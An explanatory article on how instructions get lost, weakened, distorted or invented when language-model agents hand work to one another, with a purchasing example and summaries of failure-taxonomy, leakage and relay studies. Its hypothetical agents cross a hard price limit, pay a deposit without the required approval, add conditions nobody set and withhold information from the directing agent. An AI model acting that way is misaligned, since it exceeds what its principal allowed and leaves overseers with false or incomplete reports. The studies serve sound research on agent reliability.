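# Instruction loss and misinterpretation at handoffs between language-model agents

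## What a handoff between agents is and what can go wrong in it

A language-model agent is a language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that can use tools to do things such as search the web, edit files, send messages or pay an invoice. Developers often put several agents on one job. An orchestrator takes the request, splits it up and assigns the pieces to subagents, which work separately and report back. The principal is the person or organisation they all act for.

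In a handoff, one agent passes work to another through a text. The text that tells the receiving agent what to do is called its brief. In common designs, the orchestrator writes a new brief instead of forwarding the principal's message, and a condition that mattered to the principal can be lost or changed. If the subagent delegates in turn, the instructions are rewritten again. A series of handoffs from the principal to the agent that acts is called a delegation chain.

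Suppose a firm tells its assistant to buy 40 office chairs, none of them leather, by 14 March for at most $180 each including delivery. The assistant must not reveal the price ceiling and must ask before paying any deposit. The goal is to buy 40 chairs. Everything else is a constraint on how the agents may reach it, and we can count six: the price ceiling, its inclusion of delivery, the date, the material, the secrecy of the ceiling and the approval of deposits. The ceiling is a hard limit, which no agent may cross or trade against anything else. It is also the firm's reservation price, the highest price at which it still prefers a deal to no deal. The assistant briefs a procurement agent, which briefs a negotiating agent. The negotiating agent writes to the sellers but never sees the firm's message.

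### What the subagent receives

Anthropic describes this handoff in detail for Claude Code, its programming agent. Claude, the main agent, writes a message summarising the task, and the subagent works from that message in a fresh context window, the text a model can take in at one time. The subagent does not see the conversation with the user or the files that Claude has already read. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a guide for developers who build their own applications on the same software, states more strictly that the prompt string is the only content the developer passes from parent to subagent.

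Besides the brief, the subagent's context holds a system prompt (standing instructions that define its role), descriptions of its tools and, usually, the project's instruction files. A purchasing rule that the firm keeps in such a file would normally reach the negotiating agent, but a rule that somebody typed to the assistant this morning reaches it only if the assistant and the procurement agent both include it in their briefs. Anthropic advises users who ask Claude to delegate to restate any rule that must reach the subagent, but Claude still writes the brief. The subagent has no tool for asking the user questions and can at most message another agent.

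OpenAI's API has a similar arrangement. A root agent creates subagents, gives each an initial message and uses a setting named `fork_turns` to choose how much of the earlier conversation to send along. Subagents can create their own subagents, with no fixed limit on depth. Claude Code allows three layers below the main conversation by default, and the chair order needs only two.

A subagent can inherit the entire conversation if the design allows it. Claude Code calls this option a "fork", and by default Claude can start one on its own initiative. OpenAI's Agents SDK uses the word "handoff" more narrowly, to mean that a new agent takes over and by default sees the entire conversation. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* distinguishes this from a manager-style design, in which the main agent calls specialists as helpers and stays responsible for the final answer. Rewriting errors occur mostly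 in designs that give the new agent a fresh context. A full copy of the conversation preserves the firm's wording, although an agent can still misread it.

An agent can also hand work to itself through compaction, which replaces its long working history with a shorter summary so that it can carry on after its context window has filled up. This counts as a handoff because the agent after the reset has only the summary's version of the earlier instructions. In *SemaClaw*, which presents an open-source framework for personal agents, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that if the summary omits an early constraint, no warning appears, later reasoning builds on the gap, and nobody can recover the constraint once the original history is gone. They argue this from design and did not measure how often it happens. Both Claude Code and OpenAI's interface compact each subagent's history separately,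 so a chain of three agents may involve considerably more than two rewrites. For example, the assistant might spend hours comparing suppliers, compact its history, and then brief the procurement agent from its own summary of what the firm wanted.

### Why designers restrict the view

Designers most often cite attention as the reason for not showing every agent everything. OpenAI's *Subagents* distinguishes "context pollution", in which noisy intermediate output buries useful information, from "context rot", in which performance degrades as less relevant detail fills the conversation. A larger context window would not obviously fix either problem. In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, Garg (2026), an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, reports a session with four subagents in which a casual status check pulled a subagent's raw transcript into the main conversation. The transcript added tens of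 thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models process) to every later turn. Garg now thinks the value of a subagent lies in what it keeps out of the orchestrator's context, though he calls this a belief and bases it on one incident. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* gives a simpler example, in which a lookup agent reads a customer's full order history and returns only the 50 to 100 tokens that the main agent needs.

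These are mainly reasons to shield the orchestrator from subagents' output, and much weaker reasons to shield a subagent from the principal's request. The firm's message about the chairs is under thirty words long, so lack of room cannot explain leaving any of it out of a brief.

Cost is often another reason to keep a handoff short. A model has to process everything in its context, and a short brief to a cheap model costs less than a long history sent to an expensive one. One user on OpenAI's forum, in the thread *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, recommends passing none of the parent's history by default and all of it only when the task requires it. However, OpenAI warns that subagents use more tokens in total than a comparable run with a single agent. According to Anthropic, a fork costs less than a fresh subagent when the task needs the same context, because the fork reuses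 text the system has already processed.

In the chair order, privacy is a better reason to limit what the negotiating agent sees. That agent talks to outsiders, and anything in its context could end up in a message to a seller. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,979 recorded runs from AgentLeak, a benchmark for privacy leaks in multi-agent systems. Without any defence, messages between agents leaked protected information in 68.8 percent of runs, and final outputs did so in 27.2 percent. Because the benchmark is about leakage, the percentages don't show how often leaks would happen in an ordinary office, but they suggest that internal messages should be treated with at least as much suspicion as final outputs. If the negotiating agent is another company's service, the firm is also unlikely to want to send it the assistant's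 whole conversation, and the service may be unable to accept it.

Anthropic further argues for short briefs on the grounds that the main agent still has all the user's standing rules when it reads a subagent's results, so most rules need not reach the subagent. This seems right for a subagent that searches files, but it fails for one whose actions cannot be undone. By the time the procurement agent reads the negotiating agent's report, the negotiating agent may already have told the seller the ceiling or paid the deposit. Anthropic also conceded, in a 2025 account of its research system, that multi-agent systems were a poor fit for work in which all agents must share the same context. The chair order is partly work of this kind, since several of its conditions apply to every agent that deals with a seller.

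### Five kinds of error

In an omission, the procurement agent might leave out the rule about deposits and write: "Source 40 office chairs, no leather, at up to $180 each including delivery, by 14 March. Keep the ceiling confidential." The brief looks complete, and the negotiating agent, unaware of the rule, pays a seller 25 percent in advance, $1,800 on a $7,200 order, to hold the price. The person in charge can easily overlook an omission. Garg assumed that the skills (packages of instructions) active in his main session would also govern the subagents, but the orchestrator has to pass them on explicitly. Briefs can also omit much of the task itself. According to ZenML's summary of how Anthropic built its research system, early instructions were as brief as "research the semiconductor shortage", and without detailed task descriptions, agents duplicated work or left gaps.

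Some omissions are deliberate and sound. The procurement agent could withhold the $180 ceiling and tell the negotiating agent to bring back the best offer and agree to nothing. The negotiating agent cannot leak the ceiling, and the procurement agent applies it when the offer comes in. This works only as long as the negotiating agent really cannot commit the firm.

Softening keeps the constraint in the brief but weakens it, as when "no leather" becomes "preferably not leather". If a seller then offers $15 off per chair for a version with leather armrests, the negotiating agent could trade away a requirement that the firm never made negotiable.

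In a distortion, the wording stays firm but a value or the goal changes. "$180 including delivery" becomes "$180 plus delivery", and with delivery at $12 a chair the firm pays $7,680, which is $480 too much. Or the goal changes from buying chairs within a limit to getting the lowest possible price, and the negotiating agent is still haggling on 15 March. Li and colleagues give a programming example in which "do not delete outside auth", a rule that protects everything except one directory, becomes "clean up irrelevant files", which turns a ban on deleting into an instruction to delete. They offer this as an illustration and don't claim that an agent wrote it. They call all such losses, distortions and weakenings "constraint drift". These categories overlap, and their example could equally be classed as an omission.

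An agent can also invent instructions. Suppose the procurement agent adds "only consider suppliers who accept payment after 30 days", perhaps because many firms buy that way. This firm never asked for that condition, and it may exclude the cheapest seller. The negotiating agent is unlikely to notice, because the firm's conditions and the procurement agent's guesses look alike in the text it receives. In Claude Code, a subagent also treats messages from the agent that launched it as normal direction for its task.

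An agent can also misread a correct brief. The firm wrote "by 14 March" and meant that the chairs should be in the office by then. Both briefs repeat the phrase exactly, but the negotiating agent places the order on 14 March for delivery in April. Comparing the texts would not reveal the error, because the ambiguity was in the firm's own words. Exact copying can even cause a misreading. If the firm had written "ask me before paying a deposit" and the procurement agent had pasted the line into its own brief, "me" would have referred to the procurement agent, and the negotiating agent would have sought approval from it instead of the firm.

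### Retention, binding force and compliance

There are three separate things to check about a constraint after a handoff. Retention is whether the text the agent hands over still states it. Binding force is whether the text still presents it as something that must stop or restrict action. Compliance is whether the receiving agent acts within it. In the chair order, one of these can hold while another fails, as follows.

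- The brief omits the leather rule, but the cheapest suitable chairs happen to be mesh and the negotiating agent buys those. Retention has failed and the purchase complies. (Strictly, a constraint that is missing from a text has no binding force there either, so binding force is worth scoring only for constraints that are still present.)
- The brief contains the line "the client would like to hear about deposits", and the negotiating agent, being cautious, asks before it pays one. The constraint is there and the agent complied with it. Only the binding force has gone.
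- The brief contains the line "Hard limit: $180 per chair including delivery. Do not exceed it." The negotiating agent accepts $184 to close the deal. Retention and binding force are intact and compliance has failed.

The distinction matters because each check misses some failures. Somebody who inspects only the purchase would pass the mesh chairs and the deposit that went through approval, although the same two briefs could easily lead to a violation with the next seller. Somebody who searches the briefs for the word "deposit" would count the softened line as a success. Li and colleagues warn of this second mistake when they write that a constraint can still appear in a prompt or summary but no longer govern the action that matters.

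The messages needed for these checks can be hard to get. OpenAI's interface encrypts messages between agents in the output developers receive, so developers cannot read the briefs there and compare them with the request. Subagents' reports are an imperfect substitute, because a parent agent may summarise them.

### How small losses compound

Suppose the chair order goes through three handoffs: the assistant compacts its history, then briefs the procurement agent, which briefs the negotiating agent. If each constraint independently survives each handoff with probability 0.95, a given constraint survives all three with probability 0.95³, or about 0.857. Six constraints must each survive three handoffs, so the probability that all six arrive is 0.95¹⁸, or about 0.40.

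On average, a little over five of the six constraints survive the chain, so a typical final brief would look fairly good. But about 60 percent of runs would lose at least one constraint, and the firm cannot know in advance whether that will be the one about the leather or the one about the deposit. For all six to survive the chain with probability 0.95, each would have to survive each handoff with probability of about 0.997.

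The figure of 0.95 is an illustration, and the calculation assumes that losses are independent and equally likely for every constraint and every handoff. Unequal losses need not change the result much. If three of the constraints never fail and the other three survive each handoff with probability 0.90, the average is still 0.95 and all six arrive with probability 0.39. Dependence matters far more. If an agent either copies the whole list of conditions or drops all of it, the probability that all six arrive rises to 0.857. If no run loses more than one constraint, that probability falls to about 0.14, even though each constraint has the same survival rate as before. The calculation also treats every loss as permanent, which would be wrong for a chain with re-grounding, where a later agent sees the principal's original text beside the brief. A survival rate from a single handoff is therefore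 weak evidence about a chain, and experimenters have to test the assumptions by following several constraints through several handoffs in the same run.

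## Counting failures in recorded multi-agent runs

A multi-agent run can leave a trace, a log of the agents' messages and actions. Researchers can read traces and count how often each kind of failure appears. The best-known count is in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Its headline percentages measure something much broader than how often agents lose instructions.

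### Building the taxonomy

Cemri and colleagues started with about 150 traces from five frameworks (software packages for running several agents together). The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines. Six annotators read them and developed failure categories from what they found instead of using a fixed list, a method known as grounded theory. Three annotators then labelled the same small batches separately, compared their labels and revised the definitions where they disagreed.

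The study measured agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa. If two annotators agree on a proportion p_o of labels and would agree on a proportion p_e by chance, then κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), so 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The correction for chance matters because most failure modes are absent from most runs, and two annotators who never used a rare label would agree about it every time. Kappa reached 0.88, and it was 0.79 on frameworks and benchmarks that had not been used to write the definitions. Both values are high, but the annotators had settled the definitions together, and a newcomer working from the written definitions might agree with them less.

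OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was given the definitions and some examples so that it could label more runs than people could read. It matched the human labels 94 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. The public dataset now holds 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, and nearly all the labels come from a model. These labels are good enough for counting common failures but riskier for rare ones. If a failure occurs in 2 percent of runs and the model wrongly reports it in 1 percent of the others, about a third of the reports are false even if the model misses no real cases.

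The October 2025 version has 14 failure modes. The shares below are percentages of all failure labels, and one run can carry several labels.

| Category | Failure mode | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design issues (44.2%) | Disobeying the task specification | An agent breaks a stated requirement of the task | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying the role specification | An agent acts outside its assigned role | 1.5% |
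| | Step repetition | Agents redo finished work | 15.7% |
| | Loss of conversation history | An agent loses recent context and falls back to an earlier state | 2.8% |
| | Unaware of termination conditions | Agents do not recognise when to stop | 12.4% |
| Inter-agent misalignment (32.3%) | Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts without good reason | 2.2% |
| | Failing to ask for clarification | An agent proceeds on unclear or incomplete information | 6.8% |
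| | Task derailment | Agents drift away from the objective | 7.4% |
| | Information withholding | An agent does not share something important that it knows | 0.85% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | An agent disregards what another agent contributed | 1.9% |
| | Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent's action contradicts its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Task verification (23.5%) | Premature termination | Agents stop before the work is complete | 6.2% |
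| | No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result properly | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect verification | An agent checks the result and reaches the wrong verdict | 9.1% |

Other percentages circulate because the study changed as it grew. An earlier workshop version, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, had four annotators and sorted 18 failure modes into four categories. The second version of the full paper had the current 14 modes but used just over 200 traces. It attributed 41.77 percent of failures to "specification issues", 36.94 percent to inter-agent misalignment and 21.30 percent to task verification. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quotes these figures. The first category has since been renamed "system design issues", which fits better because step repetition and missed stopping points account for 28.1 of its current 44.2 percentage points.

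These changes don't show that agents improved or got worse between versions, because the later dataset is about eight times as large and has a different mix of frameworks, tasks and models. For example, the share for failing to ask for clarification fell from 11.65 to 6.8 percent, but the change of sample could easily explain that.

### The modes that concern instructions

Five of the modes are fairly directly about whether an instruction reaches the agent that needs it and affects what that agent does. The most common of these is disobeying the task specification. In one example from Cemri and colleagues, a user asked ChatDev, a framework whose agents play roles in a software company, for a chess game that accepts standard notation such as "Qd4". The finished game accepted pairs of coordinates instead. We cannot tell from the failure label whether some agent left the notation out of its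 message or the programming agent read about it and did something else.

Failing to ask and withholding information can occur together. In a run on AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates everyday apps, a supervisor had the wrong login details for a phone app. The phone agent could see the required username format in the app's documentation, but it didn't tell the supervisor, and the supervisor didn't ask. After several failed attempts the supervisor gave up. Here the agent doing the work should have passed information to the agent directing it. A procurement agent could fail in the same way if a seller told it that delivery takes six weeks and it reported only the price.

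Loss of conversation history resembles a bad compaction. An assistant with this problem might forget the firm's correction from this morning and continue with yesterday's order. Ignoring another agent's input is different, because the agent did receive the information. If that input was a constraint, the agent retained it but didn't comply with it.

Together the five modes account for about 24 percent of the labels, which does not mean that 24 percent of runs, or even of failures, involve a lost instruction.

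A failure mode's share of labels can differ widely from the share of runs it affects. Disobeying the task specification accounts for 11.8 percent of the labels in the full dataset, but it occurred in 217 of the 400 runs in the paper's breakdown, or 54 percent. If an unrelated change made agents repeat fewer steps, disobedience would make up a larger share of the labels even if no more runs disobeyed the specification. Some successful runs also carry failure labels, so a label doesn't establish that the failure caused the run to fail.

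The categories also mix handoff problems with problems inside a single agent. Reasoning-action mismatch, the largest mode under inter-agent misalignment, can occur within one agent. In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) searched runs labelled with inter-agent misalignment for cases where one agent had failed to account for what another knew, believed or intended. They set aside 258 runs from the framework AG2, in which a solver worked with a proxy that only executed code, so there was no other agent's knowledge to overlook. Of the 242 runs they coded from other frameworks, only 39 clearly qualified. In one of these, a supervisor worked with account passwords when the Spotify agent needed an access token.

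Those 39 runs are 16 percent of the 242, but this too is a poor estimate of information loss. Ishfaq and Melo wanted material for a benchmark, so they also required each run to support a clear question with a clear answer. They coded 13 runs from ChatDev and excluded all of them as ambiguous, often because a design setting in the framework could have caused the same failure. Some excluded runs may well contain lost instructions.

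Annotators can also miss lost instructions. If a checking agent approves leather chairs because nobody gave it the leather rule, an annotator could reasonably record the failure as incorrect verification. If an agent without the rule complies by luck, as with the mesh chairs, the annotator may find no failure to record. To count lost instructions, a researcher has to know what information the first agent had, what it wrote in the brief and what the second agent did.

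### Tracing a missing field name

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) has all three pieces of information for one small part of a larger task. The benchmark tests whether a model can build a working agent for a business. The model interviews a simulated business user, builds the agent and submits it for testing on new cases. In the paper's own setup, an orchestrator handles the interview and gives the programming to a subagent. Each assignment starts a new conversation, in which the subagent gets two free-text fields written by the orchestrator. The subagent can also open files saved in a shared workspace, but it can't see the interview or the instructions given to the orchestrator.

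One of those instructions concerns attached documents, whose contents a program can find only in a field named `file_data`. In one build, Claude Opus 4.8 had to make an agent that reviews documents for violations of company policy. The orchestrator's brief mentioned an optional list of files but left out the field name, so the subagent guessed and wrote code that tried `content`, `data` and `b64`. The finished agent never saw the document under review and scored 0.37 out of 1. A similar build, whose brief named the field, scored 0.50. The gap is too small for someone looking only at the scores to suspect that one of the agents had no document to review.

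Srivastava and colleagues audited 292 builds for failures like this and sorted them by where the information went missing:

- In a hand-off loss, the orchestrator had the field name but passed it to no subagent. The equivalent in the chair order is a procurement agent that knows the rule about deposits and leaves it out of the brief.
- In an elicitation gap, the orchestrator never obtained the information. The assistant might never have asked whether "by 14 March" referred to the order or the delivery.
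- In an implementation error, the subagent was told and still got it wrong, like a negotiating agent that knows the ceiling is $180 and accepts $184.

Hand-off loss affected 29 of the 292 builds, or 9.9 percent. All 29 involved the attachment field, which mattered in only 126 builds, so the rate among those was 23 percent. The losses were concentrated in the document-review task, which had 24 in 42 builds, while a task on customer calls had one in 42. The specification for the calls task repeats that the agent must decode `file_data` to read the transcript, whereas the one for document review has no section on the interface. This suggests that stating a detail where the orchestrator is already looking makes its loss much less likely, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

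The audit also found 25 failures involving the fields that the finished agent had to include in its answers. Of these, 19 were elicitation gaps and six were implementation errors. Better briefs would not have prevented any of the 19, because the orchestrator had never obtained those requirements. Elicitation was a wider weakness. Even the best model, Claude Opus 5, elicited only 65 percent of the requirements that the simulated user could supply, compared with 83 percent for human participants.

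In the document-review task, builds with a hand-off loss scored 0.18 on average and the rest scored 0.44. The missing field can't account for all of that difference, because weaker models lost the field more often and would probably have scored lower anyway. The two builds described above differ by 0.13, half the average gap, but one pair isn't enough to determine the size of the effect either.

The 9.9 percent figure is a lower bound on lost information, because the audit could search briefs for exact field names but not for business rules or the user's answers. When the orchestrator supplied a detail only after the subagent had written the code, the audit also counted that as an implementation error. On the other hand, field names are unusually easy to lose because any paraphrase changes them, while an instruction like "no leather" keeps its meaning when reworded as "not leather" or "any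 material except leather".

Three of the models also worked in their makers' own programming tools, where the agent that reads the interface file normally writes the code. In 54 builds there, they never failed to read attachments. The authors plan to give the subagent the interface specification as a file, a form of re-grounding that should remove this loss. They also suspect that other lost context partly explains why Opus 5 does worse in their setup than in Claude Code. The evidence for that is weak, since Opus 5 did better in Claude Code (59.1 percent to 44.7) only when the authors told it to test and improve its own work. Without that stage, it did better in their setup (55.7 percent to 51.7).

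### Why failed debates look different

In a multi-agent debate, several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, built a taxonomy of failures from 3,211 debates that ran for more than one round and ended with a wrong answer. The debates used open-weight models and covered tasks such as medical questions, financial questions and programming. Failures of recovery or correction appeared in 94.9 percent of these debates, and failures of consensus or decision, such as agreeing too early, in 83.4 percent. A single debate can contain both kinds of failure.

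Agents in successful debates also made plenty of mistakes, but they were much more likely to correct them than agents in failed debates. Of 500 successful debates, 91.2 percent contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35 percent. Premature consensus appeared in 20 percent of successful debates and 71 percent of failed ones, and a wrong framing persisted through the discussion in 8 percent of successful debates and 60 percent of failed ones. The comparison is informative because the model that labelled the errors did not know how each debate had turned out.

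This tells us little about briefing, because in a standard debate every agent gets the same question and none depends on another's paraphrase to learn the task. The agents also see competing answers, which give them repeated chances to notice an error. The negotiating agent in the chair order has no such advantage. If its brief says "$180 plus delivery", no other agent in the conversation can point out that delivery was supposed to be included. Adding agents that work from the same faulty brief wouldn't supply the missing fact, and their agreement might make the result look more reliable than it is. Pitre and colleagues found something similar in debates. Going from three to seven agents did not significantly reduce failures, while giving agents retrieved evidence cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6 to 36.4 percent.

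### What traces cannot settle

A trace can show that an agent left out a condition and that the work later failed, but to find out whether the omission caused the failure, somebody has to restore the condition and run the task again, as in experiments that vary only what a later agent sees. When Cemri and colleagues modified ChatDev, clearer role instructions raised its success rate on a set of programming tasks from 25.0 to 34.4 percent, and rearranging the agents raised it to 40.6 percent. Disobeying a role accounts for only 1.5 percent of labels in the full dataset, so a failure mode's share of labels may be a poor guide to how much a fix would help. But the new instructions could have affected several modes at once, and Cemri and colleagues did not test whether more complete briefs would help. *DCFA* (2026), a paper on tracing failures to their sources, still calls the question of why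 and how agent systems leave their intended course a critical research gap.

Benchmark traces also cannot show how often systems fail in ordinary use. The traces in Cemri and colleagues' dataset come from benchmark tasks, mostly programming, mathematics and general questions. Hayes, in an article for the news site Forkast, calls them "production failure traces" and reports that 79 percent of multi-agent failures are problems of specification and coordination. That figure matches the second version of the paper, but the article's shares for individual failure modes come from the latest version, where the corresponding total is 76.5 percent.

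*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* mentions a catalogue of 63 incidents in production, but a failure rate cannot be calculated from it without the number of runs that went well. The literature on failures between agents is also small. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) collected 27 papers on the failures of language-model agents, and only two were mainly about coordination between agents.

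Another problem is that the dataset draws on older models, including GPT-4o, early Claude models and CodeLlama, and failure profiles vary a great deal from model to model. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* applies the same 14 modes to 310 traces of agents handling IT incidents, and reports an average of 2.6 failure modes per trace for Gemini-3-Flash. In their own account of that study, Cemri, Pan and Stoica give 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B.

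Srivastava and colleagues' audit tested more recent models and focused more specifically on handoffs. GPT-OSS-120B lost the field name in 8 of 18 builds, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in 4 of 18 each, and Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 in none. The trend is encouraging, but 18 builds are too few to show that a model is safe to rely on. Even with zero losses in 18 builds, the true loss rate could be as high as about 15 percent at 95 percent confidence, assuming the builds were independent and equally likely to lose the name. That is far above the roughly 0.3 percent that would be acceptable for the chair order.

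## Copying a brief from agent to agent over several steps

Recorded runs rarely show how much of an instruction each handoff loses, because the agents are also working on the task. Researchers can measure the loss separately by passing a text from one model to the next and comparing each version with the original. This also tests the chair-order calculation's assumption that each handoff loses about as much as the one before. The experiments of 2024 and 2025 found that texts could change a great deal. A 2026 experiment with work briefs found that a capable model loses almost nothing when instructed to pass on the whole brief.

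### Telephone games between language models

Psychologists have passed stories down lines of people since the 1930s to see how the stories change, as in the game of telephone. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, did this with six language models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3. The three tasks were to rephrase a text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. For every model and task, the researchers ran each of 20 human-written texts through five chains of 50 steps and measured the text's length, reading difficulty, positivity and toxicity after each step.

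They wanted to know whether texts that start out different become more alike. Research on cultural evolution calls the state they approach an attractor. To find it, they fitted a line that predicts a property at the end of a chain from its value at the start:

final value = I + s × initial value

If s lies between −1 and 1, repeated chains approach an attractor at I / (1 − s), and 1 − s measures the strength of the pull toward it. If I is 400 characters and s is 0.5, for example, the attractor is 800 characters. One chain would lengthen a text of 200 characters to 500 and shorten a text of 2,000 to 1,400.

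Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor in this sense. Attraction was weakest when models rephrased the text and strongest when they continued it, so looser instructions led to more convergence. Differences between models after one step could also reverse later. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's texts were less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one step, but Llama3-8B's were much less toxic after nine.

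Rephrasing is the closest of these tasks to passing on a brief, which is mildly reassuring. However, none of the four measures covers factual accuracy, so "no leather" could become "leather" with hardly any change in length or tone.

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested factual accuracy in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*. They had models translate English documents of 100 to 200 words into another language and back, up to 100 times. A separate judge model then broke each result into single claims and compared them with the original. On news articles, Llama-3.1-8B lost factual accuracy about four and a half times as fast when translating through Thai as through French. They suggest this is because the models had seen less Thai in training.

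One of the Thai chains began with a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After two round trips, the car was worth "up to £50,000". After ten, a bus had been fined $50,000, and after 50, the bus was receiving $50,000 in compensation. In a purchasing chain, the first change is more worrying than the later ones, because it reads well and a search for the number would not catch it.

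Mohamed and colleagues conclude that distortion is unavoidable but that designers can reduce it. A stricter prompt preserved more of the facts, as did a lower temperature (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words). "Unavoidable" seems too strong, because at a temperature close to zero, accuracy slipped in the first two round trips and then stabilised, so the distortion did not keep building up along the chain.

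The models were also small, at seven to nine billion parameters, and translating into Thai and back is harder than repeating English. But factual accuracy also declined when the same models only rephrased English articles 100 times.

### Twelve facts over six steps

In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026), an independent researcher, tested a task much closer to a handoff. Zeng wrote a program that generates work briefs about software migrations, technical incidents and logistics. Each brief contains twelve facts, such as who owns the task, the deadline in days, the budget, which step must come first and what nobody may do. Because the program chose the facts, Zeng knew exactly which answers were right.

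The first agent receives the brief and must restate all of it in an assigned format. Each later agent sees only the message before its own, and the chain runs for six steps. At every step, a grader model that hasn't seen the original brief reads the message and answers twelve questions about it, and a program compares the answers with the true facts. Recall is the share of questions the grader answers correctly. A second score is the number of facts that still appear in their original wording. It requires no grader, but it also falls when an agent rewords a fact without changing its meaning.

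Zeng compared a strong relay model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, with a weak one, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has 1.5 billion parameters and ran on a single consumer graphics card. DeepSeek-v4-flash graded every message from both, so a low score for the weak relay cannot be due to a weak grader.

There were five formats:

- Free prose came with no further rules.
- Precise prose added one instruction, to convey every fact and keep numbers, names and codes verbatim.
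- JSON, a common data format with labelled fields, had six fixed fields here: title, people, quantities, constraints, dependencies and prohibitions.
- Triples put each fact on a line with three parts, such as "chair | maximum price | $180".
- Key-value lines gave each fact a label that the model made up, such as "max_price_per_chair: 180".

With the strong relay, recall after six steps was at least 0.973 in every format. Precise prose scored 1.000 over 100 briefs and JSON scored 0.998. Key-value lines scored lowest, and almost all of their loss happened when the first agent converted the brief. Someone who measured only that first step and assumed the same loss at each later one would have predicted a recall of about 0.85 after six steps instead of 0.973.

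The perfect score is also relevant to the chair order, which needed all its conditions to arrive in at least 95 percent of runs. With no losses in 100 chains, the true share of briefs that lose a fact could be as high as about 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. That is within the firm's tolerance, and these briefs had twice as many facts and handoffs as the chair order. But the estimate applies only to briefs like Zeng's, which are short, dense, in English and built from templates. A real request may bury a condition in a long conversation or state it only partly.

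Real agents also do other work while they pass messages on, so Zeng ran a second test with the strong relay in which each agent first explained which part of the brief was most urgent. A program removed the explanation before forwarding the rest. Messages grew by 24 to 53 percent, but recall changed by less than two points in every format. The extra task was light, and Zeng did not try it on the weak relay, which had far more room to get worse.

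DeepSeek-v4-flash might be unusually good at reading its own messages. Zeng partly addressed this possibility by running a second strong model, mimo-v2.5-pro, and scoring it only on exact wording. Precise prose and JSON again stayed above 0.99, although the run stopped early, with only 66 to 76 complete chains per format.

Recall mostly measures whether facts are retained. If "within 14 days" became "ideally within 14 days", the grader could still answer "14" and the fact would count as intact, even though the deadline was no longer binding. Nobody acted on the final messages, so the experiment did not test compliance. Because recall averages over all twelve facts, a high score for a weak relay could also hide poor results on prohibitions.

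### Why the format matters for a weak relay

The weak relay's recall after six steps ranged from 0.817 for precise prose to 0.612 for triples. A twelve-fact brief had lost, on average, about two facts in the best format and nearly five in the worst. Only 1 percent of the model's JSON messages were invalid, so a check for valid JSON would have passed nearly all of them.

| Format | Recall after step 1 | Recall after step 6 | Points lost between them |
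|---|---|---|---|
| Precise prose | 0.96 | 0.82 | 14.5 |
| JSON | 0.80 | 0.75 | 4.7 |
| Key-value lines | 0.77 | 0.62 | 14.2 |
| Triples | 0.82 | 0.61 | 20.7 |

Free prose lost 21.8 points over the same steps, the most of any format.

The first agent has to turn a prose brief into the assigned format, and a small model drops or garbles facts when it sorts them into fields. Later agents only have to reproduce the formatted message, but small errors still build up. With JSON, the first step causes many errors and later steps add few, which is why it ranked fourth of the five formats after one step and second after six.

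JSON's stability after the first step doesn't seem to be due only to the early loss of fragile facts. Key-value lines lost about as much at that step and then drifted three times as far as JSON. Zeng also looked separately at the facts that were correct after the first step. JSON still had 94 percent of them right after the sixth, and the other formats had between 74 and 85 percent. A likely explanation is that JSON's fixed fields give every fact a set place, while the labels in key-value lines can change at each step. But JSON was the only format with fixed fields, so the cause could equally be that models have seen a great deal of JSON in training.

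The loss at the first handoff can badly mispredict the loss over a whole chain. If every step lost as much as the first, precise prose would end at about 0.79, close to its actual 0.82, but JSON would end at 0.26, far below its actual 0.75.

For a chain as short as the chair order's, precise prose is the better choice on this evidence. The gap between it and JSON narrowed by about two points per step, so JSON might overtake it after nine or ten steps, but Zeng did not run chains that long. Precise prose also used fewer tokens with the strong relay, 143 per message against 194 for JSON, and the model used about four times as many hidden reasoning tokens to produce the JSON.

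The two prose formats differ only in the precision instruction, so comparing them shows the effect of that one sentence. It raised the weak relay's final score for exact wording from 0.707 to 0.815. It made little difference to the strong relay, whose recall on the 50 briefs that both models relayed was 0.998 without the instruction and 1.000 with it.

Zeng suggests that a strong model could convert the brief to JSON once and cheap models could then pass it along. This follows from the two kinds of loss but has not been tested. The experiment's two models are far apart in size and also differ in maker and in how they were run, so a firm that wants to use a model of, say, eight billion parameters as a relay would have to test that model.

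### Errors travel as well as facts

Zeng tested whether a strict format stops errors from spreading, as developers sometimes hope it will. After the weak relay had run for three steps, Zeng split the chain in two and, in one branch, replaced the name of the task's owner with a plausible wrong one. In one brief, Felix Okafor became Hassan Petrov. That branch carried the wrong name for three more steps, while the other carried the correct message.

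The wrong name remained at the end of 83 to 100 percent of chains, depending on the format. It remained in all of the precise-prose chains and 97 percent of the JSON chains. In the untouched branches, the true name remained at almost the same rates, 86 to 100 percent. Key-value lines lost the wrong name most often, but only because they lost information of every kind most often.

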